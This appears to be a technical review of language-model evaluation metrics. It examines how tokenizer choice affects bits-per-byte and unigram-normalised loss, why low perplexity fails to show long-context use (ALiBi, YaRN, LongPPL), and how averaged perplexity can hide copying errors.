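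$$L_u=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{u(x_i)}=\frac{B}{N}\left(\text{BPB}_{\text{model}}-\text{BPB}_{\text{unigram}}\right)$$

The term B/N on the right-hand side is the number of bytes per token, so the measure still depends on how finely the tokenizer cuts the text, which is the reason for rejecting token-level perplexity. The unigram baseline also changes with the tokenizer.

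Tao and colleagues defended the measure by showing that its correlation with bits per character was 0.989. On a fixed text, bits per character is BPB multiplied by a constant. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published chart and labelled each by model size, which ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, not counting vocabulary parameters. Nearly all of the correlation arises because larger models do better on both measures. Among models of the same size, which differ in vocabulary, the correlation ranges from −0.61 to +0.48. Subtracting each size's average from both measures reduces the overall correlation to 0.057.

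The best vocabulary size also depends on the measure. Unigram-normalised loss is lowest with a vocabulary of between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, depending on the model's size. Bits per character is lowest at 96,256 tokens for every model size, but this was the largest vocabulary in the experiment, so the optimum may be larger still.

Tao and colleagues also reported that a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens, the size their formula predicted, gave average accuracy 0.6 points higher than one of 32,000. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the formula predicts almost identical losses for the two sizes. They also found a units error in the released code. Correcting it moves the predicted optimum to about 20,000, although vocabularies from 10,000 to 64,000 fit the data almost equally well.

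### Why no measure can have every desirable property

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that the problem is not specific to these two measures. They consider three properties that a fair score might have:

- With a given tokenizer, only a model that matches the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- All untrained models get the same score, whatever their tokenizer.

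No score can have all three properties if the untrained models for tokenizers A and B make different predictions. We can prove this by contradiction, assuming that such a score exists.

1. Imagine a source of text that produces exactly what the untrained model on A predicts. For this source, the untrained model on A is the perfect model.
2. Build another model on A that gives every text the same probability as the untrained model on B. This is always possible if A can encode every text without losing information.
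3. The copy does not match the source, so by the first property its expected score is worse than that of the untrained model on A.
4. The copy makes the same predictions as the untrained model on B, so by the second property these two have the same score.
5. The untrained model on B therefore has a worse score than the untrained model on A, which contradicts the third property.

The proof uses strings of random tokens, which nobody evaluates models on in practice. Schaeffer and Koyejo require untrained models to tie on every possible source of text, because a neutral score should not depend on the choice of corpus. The theorem does not rule out a score that makes untrained models tie only on English web pages. It also assumes that a model can represent any distribution, which a network of fixed size cannot do.

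BPB has the first two properties and lacks the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained BPB would make untrained models tie, but systems with identical predictions could then get different scores. On PG-19, the byte-level model improved by 7.04 BPB during training and the one with 128,000 tokens by 3.05, so the byte-level model would win by a wide margin even though it predicts the books worst. The second property matters more than the third for judging the finished system. Subtraction is useful for the narrower question of how much a network has added to what its tokenizer already contained.

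### BPB and task scores across 85 tokenizers

Even a perfectly fair measure of prediction might not identify the tokenizer that gives the best task scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this with models that Meister had released. The models share a 24-layer architecture and were trained on the same documents in the same order, each with one of 85 tokenizers. They have between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters, depending on the vocabulary.

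Schaeffer and Koyejo used four benchmarks. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of English sentences, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, while MBPP and HumanEval ask for short programs, which must pass tests. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured BPB on each benchmark's own text, which is the problem followed by its reference answer, or for BLiMP the grammatical sentence. If lower BPB went with better results, the correlations between BPB and benchmark scores would be strongly negative.

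| Benchmark | Correlation of BPB with score | Strongest correlation the noise allows | Correlation adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 | −0.43 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 | −0.36 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 | −0.45 |

The last two columns address the most obvious objection, that the scores are too noisy to correlate with anything. When Meister trained the same configuration twice, the scores differed. On MBPP, the spread across tokenizers was only 1.2 times this random variation. If a score's spread is k times its noise, no other quantity can have an expected correlation with it stronger than

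$$\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{k^2}}$$

which is 0.55 for MBPP, or 0.51 after allowing for noise in BPB as well. Dividing the observed correlation by this limit gives a rough estimate of what it would be without noise. The three generative benchmarks then show a moderate relationship in the expected direction, though the limits themselves come from at most 17 repeated configurations. By this estimate, noise hides about half of the relationship on MBPP, a third on GSM8K and a quarter on HumanEval, but it cannot explain the result on BLiMP.

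Another reason to discount the correlations on the three generative benchmarks (GSM8K, MBPP and HumanEval) is that the models in Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparison can barely do these tasks. Meister trained a second series of models on mathematics and code because the ability to solve such problems did not appear in the general models at this size. That series trained on about 20 billion tokens, while the models in the comparison trained on 9 to 10.5 billion tokens of mostly web text, so they must be the general ones. BLiMP is much better evidence, since many of the models score above 80% on it.

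### What the bits in an answer pay for

BPB and accuracy can differ because a correct answer's loss includes things that do not affect the score. Schaeffer and Koyejo split it into three parts. Let x be the question, y* the exact text of the correct answer, F the event that the model responds with one of the available options at all, and c* the correct option. Then

$$-\log_2 P(y^*\mid x)=\underbrace{-\log_2 P(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}\;\underbrace{-\log_2 P(c^*\mid F,x)}_{\text{decision}}\;\underbrace{-\log_2 P(y^*\mid c^*,F,x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

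Suppose a model has a probability of 1/8 of responding with one of the options, then 1/2 of choosing the correct one, and then 1/2 of writing it in the reference wording. These steps contribute 3, 1 and 1 bits, for a total of 5. If a different tokenizer raises the first probability to 1/2, the total drops to 3 bits and BPB falls by 40%, even though the model is no better at choosing between the options.

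The untrained models give an extreme example on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The correct answers average 44.3 bytes. With a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the size at which BPB is lowest, they take about 135 bits each to encode, of which 95.5 are for format and 40.0 for the decision. Rendering adds no bits because each option has only one accepted text. A random guess among four options would take 2 bits, but a uniform model gives much more probability to whichever option has the fewest tokens. Each extra token makes an option about 39,000 times less likely, so a correct answer with more tokens than the other options gets almost no probability. Expanding the vocabulary to a million tokens adds 27.8 bits per answer, 20.0 of them for format, while accuracy stays at chance for every vocabulary size.

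On tasks with free-form answers, the loss also depends on how the answer is written. Many programs can pass the same tests, but the benchmark supplies only one reference program, so a model that would write an equally good program in a different style gets a higher loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that this is unavoidable. A score that only the true distribution of texts can optimise has to distinguish two models that reach the same outcomes with different wordings, which a score that depends only on outcomes cannot do.

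They then measured the parts in 49 trained models, from Meister's set and another called TokSuite, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored each benchmark once on the letter of the correct option and once on its text. The decision accounted for less than half of the BPB difference between tokenizers in all sixteen combinations of model set, benchmark and scoring method. The eight letter-scored results are weak evidence, though, because every model was at chance when answering with a letter, so the decision part could hardly vary. When the answer text was scored, the decision accounted for 3% to 46% of the difference.

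The 46% is for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, where BPB did track accuracy. Across 24 of Meister's tokenizers, the rank correlation between BPB on the correct answers and accuracy was −0.81, compared with −0.47 on MMLU and −0.37 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. HellaSwag may be a special case, because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A system that predicts human writing better has an advantage on such questions even if it ignores the passage. Still, HellaSwag is an exception to the weak correlations on the first four benchmarks.

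### How narrow is the range?

The same network trained on the same documents will have nearly the same abilities with most tokenizers, and correlations within a group of such similar models tend to be weak. Similarly, height predicts success in basketball much better in the general population than among professional players.

Other studies confirm that the range is small. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 159 models from three families. Changing the tokenizer moved average task scores by 4.5 percentage points in one family, by up to 5.0 in another, and by 1.7 to 3.8 in the third. Scores on single benchmarks sometimes differed by much more, and many of the smaller models performed near chance on several tasks. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice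 of tokenizer had a negligible effect on English tasks.

The weak correlations are therefore no evidence that BPB fails to distinguish a small model from a large one. But the results are directly relevant to someone choosing a tokenizer for a planned model, who is comparing options within this narrow range because everything else is already fixed. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, five earlier comparisons of tokenizers also reported that BPB separated the candidates more consistently than task scores did, and that the two measures sometimes disagreed.

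Meister's analysis suggests that BPB and task scores may depend on different properties of a tokenizer. Across 29 tokenizers, a measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary had a rank correlation of −0.80 with BPB on the training languages. In the models trained on mathematics and code, its correlation with MBPP scores was only 0.21. The best predictor of those scores, with a correlation of 0.61, was how often token boundaries coincide with the boundaries of names, keywords and symbols in a program. This had almost no correlation with BPB on code. Such findings call for caution, because Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 properties of tokenizers and found many strong correlations with single tasks, but none that held across languages, tasks and model families.

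### A reply: measure BPB on general text

Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenizers, answered the criticism on the social network X in October 2026. Limisiewicz argued that developers should measure BPB on held-out text from the training mixture, where it is an imperfect but "good early signal", and should not expect much from BPB on benchmark text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this too, leaving out one tokenizer with unusually poor results. BPB on Meister's held-out mixture had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, compared with −0.22 for BPB on the GSM8K problems themselves. They object that the result depends on the choice of text. BPB on multilingual text had correlations of +0.31 with BLiMP scores and +0.36 with MBPP scores, so tokenizers that did worse on the text tended to do better on the tasks. Five of Meister's tokenizers probably contribute to the BLiMP figure. Their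 vocabularies come from an algorithm that starts with a large list of candidate tokens and removes the least useful ones. All five had higher BPB across the 215 languages of FLORES+ than any BPE tokenizer in the comparison, and some of the highest BLiMP scores.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also argue, correctly, that a correlation between BPB on one kind of text and scores on another does not show that BPB measures the ability in question. But Limisiewicz claimed only that BPB is a useful signal, and the evidence for GSM8K supports this. The GSM8K correlation of −0.65 is about as strong as the noise in the scores allows, if the limit of 0.66 from the earlier comparison roughly applies. Among pairs of tokenizers whose GSM8K scores differed by less than the random variation between runs, the one with lower held-out BPB had the higher score 61% of the time. Schaeffer and Koyejo present this as weak,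 but no predictor can do much better on differences that are mostly noise. The correlations on the other benchmarks were much weaker, at −0.26 for HumanEval, −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP.

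## Long-context models: does low perplexity show use of distant text?

In 2023, few tasks were long enough to test models that accept 100,000 tokens or more, so many developers reported perplexity on books and papers instead, since it can be computed on a text of any length. If perplexity stayed low on inputs far longer than those the model had trained on, they took this as evidence that the longer context worked. Low perplexity does show that the model hasn't broken down at that length. But a model can also achieve it by predicting each token from only the few thousand before it.

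### How ALiBi and YaRN keep perplexity low

A Transformer layer compares each token with the earlier ones several times in parallel, in units called heads. ALiBi, the method from *Train Short, Test Long*, subtracts a penalty from each comparison that grows with distance. With q for the current token's query and k for an earlier token's key,

$$\text{weight of token } j\ \propto\ \exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j-m\,(i-j)\big)$$

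The slope m is fixed for each head and, in a model with eight heads, ranges from 1/2 to 1/256. At the gentlest slope, a token 1,000 places back gets about 2% of the weight of an equally good match nearby, and a token 3,000 places back gets about 0.0008%. Text that far back hardly affects the prediction, so making the input longer doesn't change the prediction much.

The next table shows an ALiBi model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, measured first on separate pieces of text and then with a moving window. The model trained on inputs of 512 tokens.

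| Input length | Separate pieces | Moving window, stride 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.73 | 17.98 |
| 1,024 | 18.81 | 17.92 |
| 1,536 | 18.50 | 18.20 |
| 2,048 | 18.48 | 18.28 |
| 3,072 | 18.40 | 18.30 |

With separate pieces, perplexity falls by 7% as the input grows, but with the moving window it rises slightly. The gain therefore comes only from reducing the early token curse, the difficulty of predicting the first tokens of each piece from little context. An ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens scored 16.96 with the moving window, so the earlier text did contain useful information that the model trained on 512 tokens couldn't use. ALiBi still prevented a collapse like that of a model with the older sinusoidal position method, whose perplexity rose from 18.35 at 512 tokens to 204 at 1,024.

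Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Some pairs complete a turn within a few tokens, while others need tens of thousands. A slow pair may never complete a turn during training, and a longer input then rotates it to angles that did not occur in training.

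*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) extended the context of RoPE models by slowing down these pairs. For Llama models, YaRN leaves a pair unchanged if it makes more than 32 turns within the original context. If the pair makes less than one turn, YaRN divides its speed by the extension factor, and for pairs in between it blends the two rules. Suppose a pair takes 20,000 tokens per turn, and the context grows 32-fold from 4,096 tokens to about 131,000. The pair rotated by up to 74 degrees over the original context, and after the change it rotates by the same amount over the new one. Two tokens 1,000 places apart now differ by about half a degree in this pair instead of 18, but the fast pairs, which YaRN leaves unchanged, still keep track of the order of nearby words.

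YaRN also sharpens the attention weights by an amount that depends on the extension factor. Peng and colleagues chose the formula for this amount by minimizing perplexity, so they used perplexity both to design the method and to test it. They then trained Llama 2 models for 400 to 600 further steps on PG-19 books in segments of 64,000 tokens, and measured perplexity on GovReport, a collection of long government reports, and Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical texts. They concluded that their models can "effectively utilize" much longer contexts. Low perplexity at 128,000 tokens is consistent with this, but equally consistent with good prediction from nearby text.

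### Three long-context models and a short one

In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues compared perplexity with task scores for three models that accept at least 100,000 tokens: a YaRN model (7 billion parameters), Yi (6 billion) and LongLoRA (7 billion). They measured perplexity on 50 PG-19 test books, split into pieces of 76,000 tokens, the longest input their machine could process. They also measured it for LLaMA2, which accepts only 4,096 tokens, by giving it the 4,000 tokens before each prediction.

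The tasks were answering questions about meeting transcripts (QMSum), answering questions about stories (NarrativeQA), and a retrieval test. In the retrieval test, the model read 3,200 lines (about 76,000 tokens), each giving a person's name and their cat's name, and then had to supply one cat's name. Hu and colleagues label the average loss "PPL" without taking the exponential, so the table also gives the usual perplexity, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

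| Model | Loss per token | Perplexity | QMSum (overlap with reference) | NarrativeQA (overlap with reference) | Names retrieved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 6.54 | 19.79 | 16.84 | 13 |
| LLaMA2, 4,000 tokens of context | 1.935 | 6.92 | – | – | – |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 7.40 | 21.53 | 18.38 | 97 |
| Yi | 2.069 | 7.92 | 20.48 | 14.49 | 76 |

YaRN has the lowest perplexity but retrieves by far the fewest names, while LongLoRA does best on every task. LLaMA2 beats two of the long-context models even though it has access to only the previous 4,000 tokens. These results show that low perplexity on a long text does not prove long-range understanding.

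These results are weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that perplexity and long-text understanding are uncorrelated. Three models are too few to establish that, and YaRN beats Yi on NarrativeQA, as their perplexities would suggest. The models also differ in ways that affect perplexity but are unrelated to their use of distant text. Yi has a larger vocabulary than the Llama-based models, so its loss per token isn't comparable with theirs. YaRN was also trained on PG-19 books, which probably helped it on the perplexity test.

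The scoring procedure also favoured LLaMA2, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because the long-context models had to start again with no context at every new piece. The effect must be small, because a typical test book of about 102,000 tokens has only one such restart. If the restart raised the average loss on the next 4,000 tokens by 0.2, the average over the whole book would rise by 0.008, far less than the gaps in the table.

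LLaMA2 does so well because context beyond 4,000 tokens lowers the average loss only slightly. Hu, Huang and Feng measured this in a follow-up paper, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, using six PG-19 books and the same three long-context models. When the context grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, the loss fell by 0.059 for YaRN, 0.063 for Yi and 0.075 for LongLoRA. At a fixed context of 2,000 tokens, the losses of YaRN and LongLoRA already differed by 0.14. A modest difference in how well two models predict from nearby text can therefore be larger than the whole improvement one of them gets from distant text.

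### A large gain on 1% of tokens

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, and 100 of them are names or numbers that a model can predict only from much earlier text. Model A uses the earlier text and gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9. Model B can't use it and gives each one a probability of 0.01. On the other 9,900 tokens, B is slightly better, with an average loss of 1.85 nats compared with 1.90 for A.

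| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 100 distant-text tokens | 0.105 | 4.605 |
| Loss on the other 9,900 tokens | 1.900 | 1.850 |
| Average loss | 1.882 | 1.878 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 6.57 | 6.54 |
| Perplexity, 100 tokens only | 1.11 | 100 |

B has the lower perplexity although it fails on every token that requires distant text. If A could no longer use distant text, its loss on each of those 100 tokens would rise by 4.5 nats, but its perplexity would rise only from 6.57 to 6.87. Few tokens in real texts require distant text either, as the name lookups in PG-19 and the citation labels in mathematics papers showed.

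### Finding the key tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, first tested this explanation on LongEval, a benchmark where the model must retrieve a number from one of many numbered lines. The correct response is a full sentence, but only the number depends on the distant line. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, Yi's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity on the number rose, as expected, from 1.49 to 2.08, but its perplexity on the rest of the sentence went only from 2.15 to 2.24, so those tokens gave almost no sign of the failure.

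Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a second model, the evaluator, to find the tokens that matter. It predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from a short context of about 4,096 tokens. Write P₀ for the evaluator's probabilities. A token counts as a key token if it passes two tests:

$$\log P_0(x_i\mid\text{long})-\log P_0(x_i\mid\text{short})>2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log P_0(x_i\mid\text{long})>-2$$

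The first test requires the long context to multiply the token's probability by more than e², or 7.4. The second requires a probability above 13.5% with the long context. For example, a name whose probability rises from 5% to 60% passes both tests. A rare word that rises from 0.1% to 10% passes the first but fails the second, because it remains hard to predict even with the long context. The first test also means that every key token had a probability below 13.5% with the short context.

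LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under evaluation on these tokens alone. If 𝒦 is the set of key tokens, then

$$\text{LongPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

On LongEval, where the answer tokens are known, the first test alone separated them from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both tests together reached 98.2%. In GovReport, fewer than 10% of tokens passed the first test. Computing a separate short context for every token would take too long, so the evaluator processes 1,024 tokens at a time, and the short context varies from 4,096 to 5,119 tokens. Scoring a document with a 7-billion-parameter model still took 11.3 seconds with a small evaluator and 56.4 seconds with a large one, compared with 2.8 seconds for ordinary perplexity. Developers can avoid most of this extra time by choosing the key tokens once and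 reusing them.

### Correlations with long-context benchmarks

Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL and ordinary perplexity for nine models on 50 GovReport documents of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared both measures with the models' scores on LongEval and two broader benchmarks, LongBench and RULER, using prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens. LongBench tests question answering, summarisation and code completion, and RULER uses synthetic tasks such as finding several hidden facts. Because lower perplexity is better, a useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with benchmark scores.

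| Score on GovReport | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity on recurring phrases | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The second row counts only phrases of three or more words that had already occurred in the document. Its weak correlations suggest that LongPPL measures more than the copying of repeated phrases. The third row includes all tokens but gives more weight to those that the long context makes easier to predict. Its correlations are also much weaker than those from a strict selection of tokens. Other thresholds gave correlations between −0.75 and −0.96, but dropping the second test removed nearly all of the correlation.

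These figures strongly favor LongPPL, but the comparison is unfair to ordinary perplexity because Fang and colleagues compare perplexity per token across models with different tokenizers. The five models with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens have perplexities from 3.59 to 4.35, and the four with larger vocabularies have perplexities from 4.82 to 5.29. Much of the variation may therefore come from token length, so bits per byte would have been a better baseline.

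Better units would not completely fix perplexity. The YaRN model in this study is based on Mistral 7B and uses the same tokenizer. Its perplexity of 4.06 is slightly better than the 4.14 of Mistral's own instruction-following version, but its LongPPL is much worse, at 3.47 compared with 2.48. This comparison is also imperfect, because instruction training tends to raise perplexity while improving a model's answers.

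The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only nine models. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation with LongBench scores runs from about −0.99 to −0.82 for LongPPL, and from −0.75 to 0.55 for ordinary perplexity. LongPPL's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a relationship between ordinary perplexity and the benchmarks.

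### Does the evaluator bias the score?

Which tokens count as key depends on what the evaluator can predict. Fang and colleagues repeated the measurement with three evaluators, and also with each model as its own evaluator.

| Model | Chosen by Qwen2 72B | Chosen by Mistral Large 2 | Chosen by Llama 3.1 8B | Chosen by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.99 | 2.33 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
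| FILM 7B | 2.28 | 2.81 | 1.95 | 1.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.48 | 3.10 | 2.11 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.66 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.65 |
| Phi-3 small | 2.66 | 2.58 | 2.28 | 1.65 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 2.67 | 2.57 | 2.19 | 1.67 |
| Yi 6B | 3.19 | 3.38 | 2.65 | 1.75 |
| CLEX 7B | 3.28 | 3.95 | 2.74 | 1.68 |
| YaRN 7B | 3.47 | 4.51 | 2.98 | 1.92 |

The bias is most extreme in the last column, where eight of the nine models score between 1.64 and 1.75, so the measure hardly distinguishes them. When a model can't use a distant passage, it gives the token a low probability. The token then fails the second test and is excluded from the score, which leaves only tokens the model already predicts well.

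A separate evaluator solves this problem for the models under test, but it can miss a connection between two distant passages. The tokens that depend on that connection then never become key tokens, and a stronger model gets no credit for predicting them. This matters more as models improve. As the evaluator, Llama 3.1 8B gave almost the same benchmark correlations as the 72-billion-parameter model, but most of the models it evaluated were of similar size and from the same period. Whether it could rank much stronger models is an open question.

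Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B both rank lower when the evaluator comes from their own family. Mistral 7B is third when Qwen2 72B chooses the tokens but sixth when Mistral Large 2 does, while Qwen2 7B rises to second with Mistral Large 2. This may be because matching tokens between different tokenizers discards those that don't line up. Mixtral comes first and Yi, CLEX and YaRN take the last three places with all three evaluators, so the large differences hold whichever evaluator is used, but the order in the middle changes.

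### Training on key tokens

Correlations between models can have many causes. A more direct test is to give key tokens more weight in training and see whether task scores improve. Fang and colleagues did this with a loss they call LongCE, which multiplies each token's ordinary loss by

$$w_i=\min\left(\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{long})}{P(x_i\mid\text{short})},\,5\right)$$

The model being trained computes each token's probability with the long context and with the short one. A token that is equally likely with both has a weight of about 1, and one that is at least five times as likely with the long context has a weight of 5.

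They trained Llama 2 7B on PG-19 for 200 steps with inputs of 32,000 tokens. LongEval accuracy was 46% with the new loss and 24% with the ordinary one. The new loss also raised the RULER score from 42.7 to 49.7, but LongBench only from 26.9 to 28.2. Its extra predictions lengthened training from 7 hours to 12.5, so it is fairer to compare the losses at equal training time. After 100 steps, or a little over 6 hours, the model trained with the new loss already scored 46% on LongEval and 48.3 on RULER. Average scores on six short tasks were the same with both losses.

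The gains were less consistent elsewhere. When the training text was mathematics and science papers, LongEval accuracy rose only from 14% to 16%, and a Mistral model gained only 0.6 points on RULER. The improvement is largest on retrieval, which fits a weighting that rewards a model for finding distant text that makes the next token likely. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* starts from the same hypothesis, that giving every token equal weight in training may limit long-context ability.

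### Do only a few tokens benefit?

The argument for key tokens depends on the assumption that distant text matters for only a small minority of tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* appears to contradict this. It doubles the context five times, from 2,000 tokens to 64,000, and counts the tokens whose loss falls at each step. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and context length, loss fell for more than 40% of tokens.

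But almost as many predictions got worse. In the last doubling, for example, 44.5% of YaRN's predictions improved and 41.8% got worse. If extra text only changed each prediction slightly at random, about half would improve and half would get worse, so the better evidence of a real benefit is that improvements outnumbered deteriorations in every case, by 2.7 to 10 percentage points. A count also treats a gain of 0.001 nats the same as a gain of 5, whereas a key token has to gain at least 2. Distant text can therefore improve nearly half of all predictions slightly but only a few by a large amount.

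The same study found that nouns and adjectives gained most, and that the first token of a word usually gained more than the rest. Tokens also gained more if the five-token phrase they completed was frequent in the added text, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. Much of the benefit on books thus seems to come from recurring phrases. This may conflict with the weak results for recurring phrases on GovReport, although the book study examined which tokens improve within a model, while the GovReport study examined which tokens separate good models from bad ones.

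Hu and colleagues also noticed that the models became more confident in their top guesses as the context grew, even when those guesses were wrong, and suggested that overconfidence might help explain the falling loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because confidence in a wrong token takes probability away from other tokens. Sharper predictions lower the average loss only if the correct tokens gain enough probability to offset the harm from confident errors.

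Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also challenge LongPPL in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They wrote solutions to a set of grade-school mathematics problems in 14 styles, from bare answers to long explanations and short programs, and trained Gemma 3 4B on each style separately. They then tested whether the original model's perplexity on the solutions predicted its accuracy after training. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy (positive means that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy), while LongPPL had only 0.60 with a short context of 64 tokens and 0.62 with 256.

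Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions are too short for a long-context correction to help. That is plausible for the shortest styles, but solutions in eight of the 14 styles average more than 256 tokens. A more basic reason the correction doesn't help is that the experiment ranks training texts for a single model, whereas LongPPL was meant to rank models on a single text. A solution in a familiar style may be easy to learn from whether or not its tokens depend on earlier ones. The result is a good reason not to replace perplexity with LongPPL everywhere, but it has little bearing on books or reports of 32,000 tokens.

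### Long-context tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually report task scores alongside perplexity. The simplest task is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a fact in a long text and asks the model for it. RULER makes this harder by using several facts or questions, and LongBench uses real documents. However, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *100-LongBench* that some needle tests are too artificial to represent how people use language models. A measure that correlates highly with RULER or LongEval scores may therefore reflect retrieval more than understanding of a long report.

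LongPPL is still used as a complement that takes less compute. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) measures prediction on short documents with C4 and on long documents with LongPPL on GovReport. It skips any document with fewer than 10 key tokens, because the score occasionally jumped to extremely large values. If a document has five key tokens and the model gives one of them a probability of one in a million, that token alone multiplies LongPPL by 16. Among 1,000 key tokens, the same token would raise LongPPL by only 1.4%.

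Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest recent example of flat perplexity alongside failed retrieval in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. They applied YaRN to a RoPE model without further training and tested it on inputs up to twice the original length. As a control, they cropped the input to the original length, which removed all earlier text. YaRN without further training behaved much like cropping. Perplexity stayed flat with both methods, and with both the model failed to retrieve facts placed far from the question.

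Gelberg and colleagues trace this to the slow pairs in RoPE. Heads that attend to related content rely mostly on these pairs, and slowing them down shifts attention between distant tokens. Heads that track the order of nearby words rely on the fast pairs, which YaRN does not change. This explains how local prediction can stay accurate, and perplexity low, while retrieval fails.

They also trained models of about half a billion parameters with different methods of handling position and gave them three needle tests at twice the training length. Their own method, DroPE, removes the position information near the end of training and then trains the model a little longer at the original length. The table gives the percentage of successes in 500 trials.

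| Method | Several facts, several questions | One fact among many | All values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No position information at any stage | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

At the original length, the RoPE and DroPE models had the same perplexity, so perplexity didn't predict the difference in the table. ALiBi is designed to keep perplexity low on long inputs, yet it fails almost completely. The test puts YaRN at a disadvantage, because Peng and colleagues normally train the model further after changing its position encoding. YaRN without this training also did poorly on a larger model, Llama 2 7B, which averaged 19.1 on three LongBench tasks, slightly below the 20.0 of the unmodified model. With DroPE, it averaged 26.1.

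Lufkin and colleagues scored the same tokens with full and with cropped input. This comparison would show whether a model gets anything from distant text, but the benefit may be too small for a task. The YaRN model that Hu and colleagues tested had received the further training, and its loss on books fell as the context grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, but it retrieved only 13 of 200 names.

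## The copying task: confidence, accuracy and averaging

LongPPL changes which tokens enter the average but still scores each one by its log-probability. Veličković and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that both the averaging and the log-probability score can mislead. Their argument about averaging uses the task of copying a string of bits, which requires no knowledge of language.

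### One wrong bit in a long string

The model reads a string of zeros and ones and must reproduce it. At each step it outputs the bit it gives the higher probability (greedy decoding). The copy is correct only if every bit matches.

Suppose a model copies strings of zeros and gives each zero a probability of 0.999. If the last bit is a one instead and the model's predictions stay the same, it gives that bit a probability of 0.001 and writes a zero. This mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, however long the string is, so its effect on the average loss shrinks as the string grows.

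| Length of string | Perplexity, all zeros (copied correctly) | Perplexity, zeros ending in a one (copied wrongly) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0010 | 1.0726 |
| 1,000 | 1.0010 | 1.0079 |
| 10,000 | 1.0010 | 1.0017 |
| 100,000 | 1.0010 | 1.0011 |

Veličković and colleagues prove that a large class of Transformers cannot avoid this. Take an endless string α, and suppose the model copies every beginning of it correctly, always giving the right bit a probability above 1/2 by at least some fixed margin. Then for any tolerance ξ, however small, and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string β of length N that the model copies wrongly, with

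$$\left|\,\text{loss}(\alpha_N)-\text{loss}(\beta_N)\,\right|<\xi$$

where α with the subscript N is the first N bits of α. If the loss on α approaches zero, the loss on the wrongly copied strings does too.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). If two inputs have the same length and the same last token, and differ in a small enough share of their tokens, the model's next-token predictions are nearly the same. This is because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. When the numbers used to compute the weights are bounded, so is the ratio between the largest and smallest weight. With a ratio of 1,000, one token among a million can contribute at most about 0.1% of the average. An early token has more influence on the few tokens right after it, but Pasten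 and colleagues show that large changes stay confined to a small share of positions in every layer.

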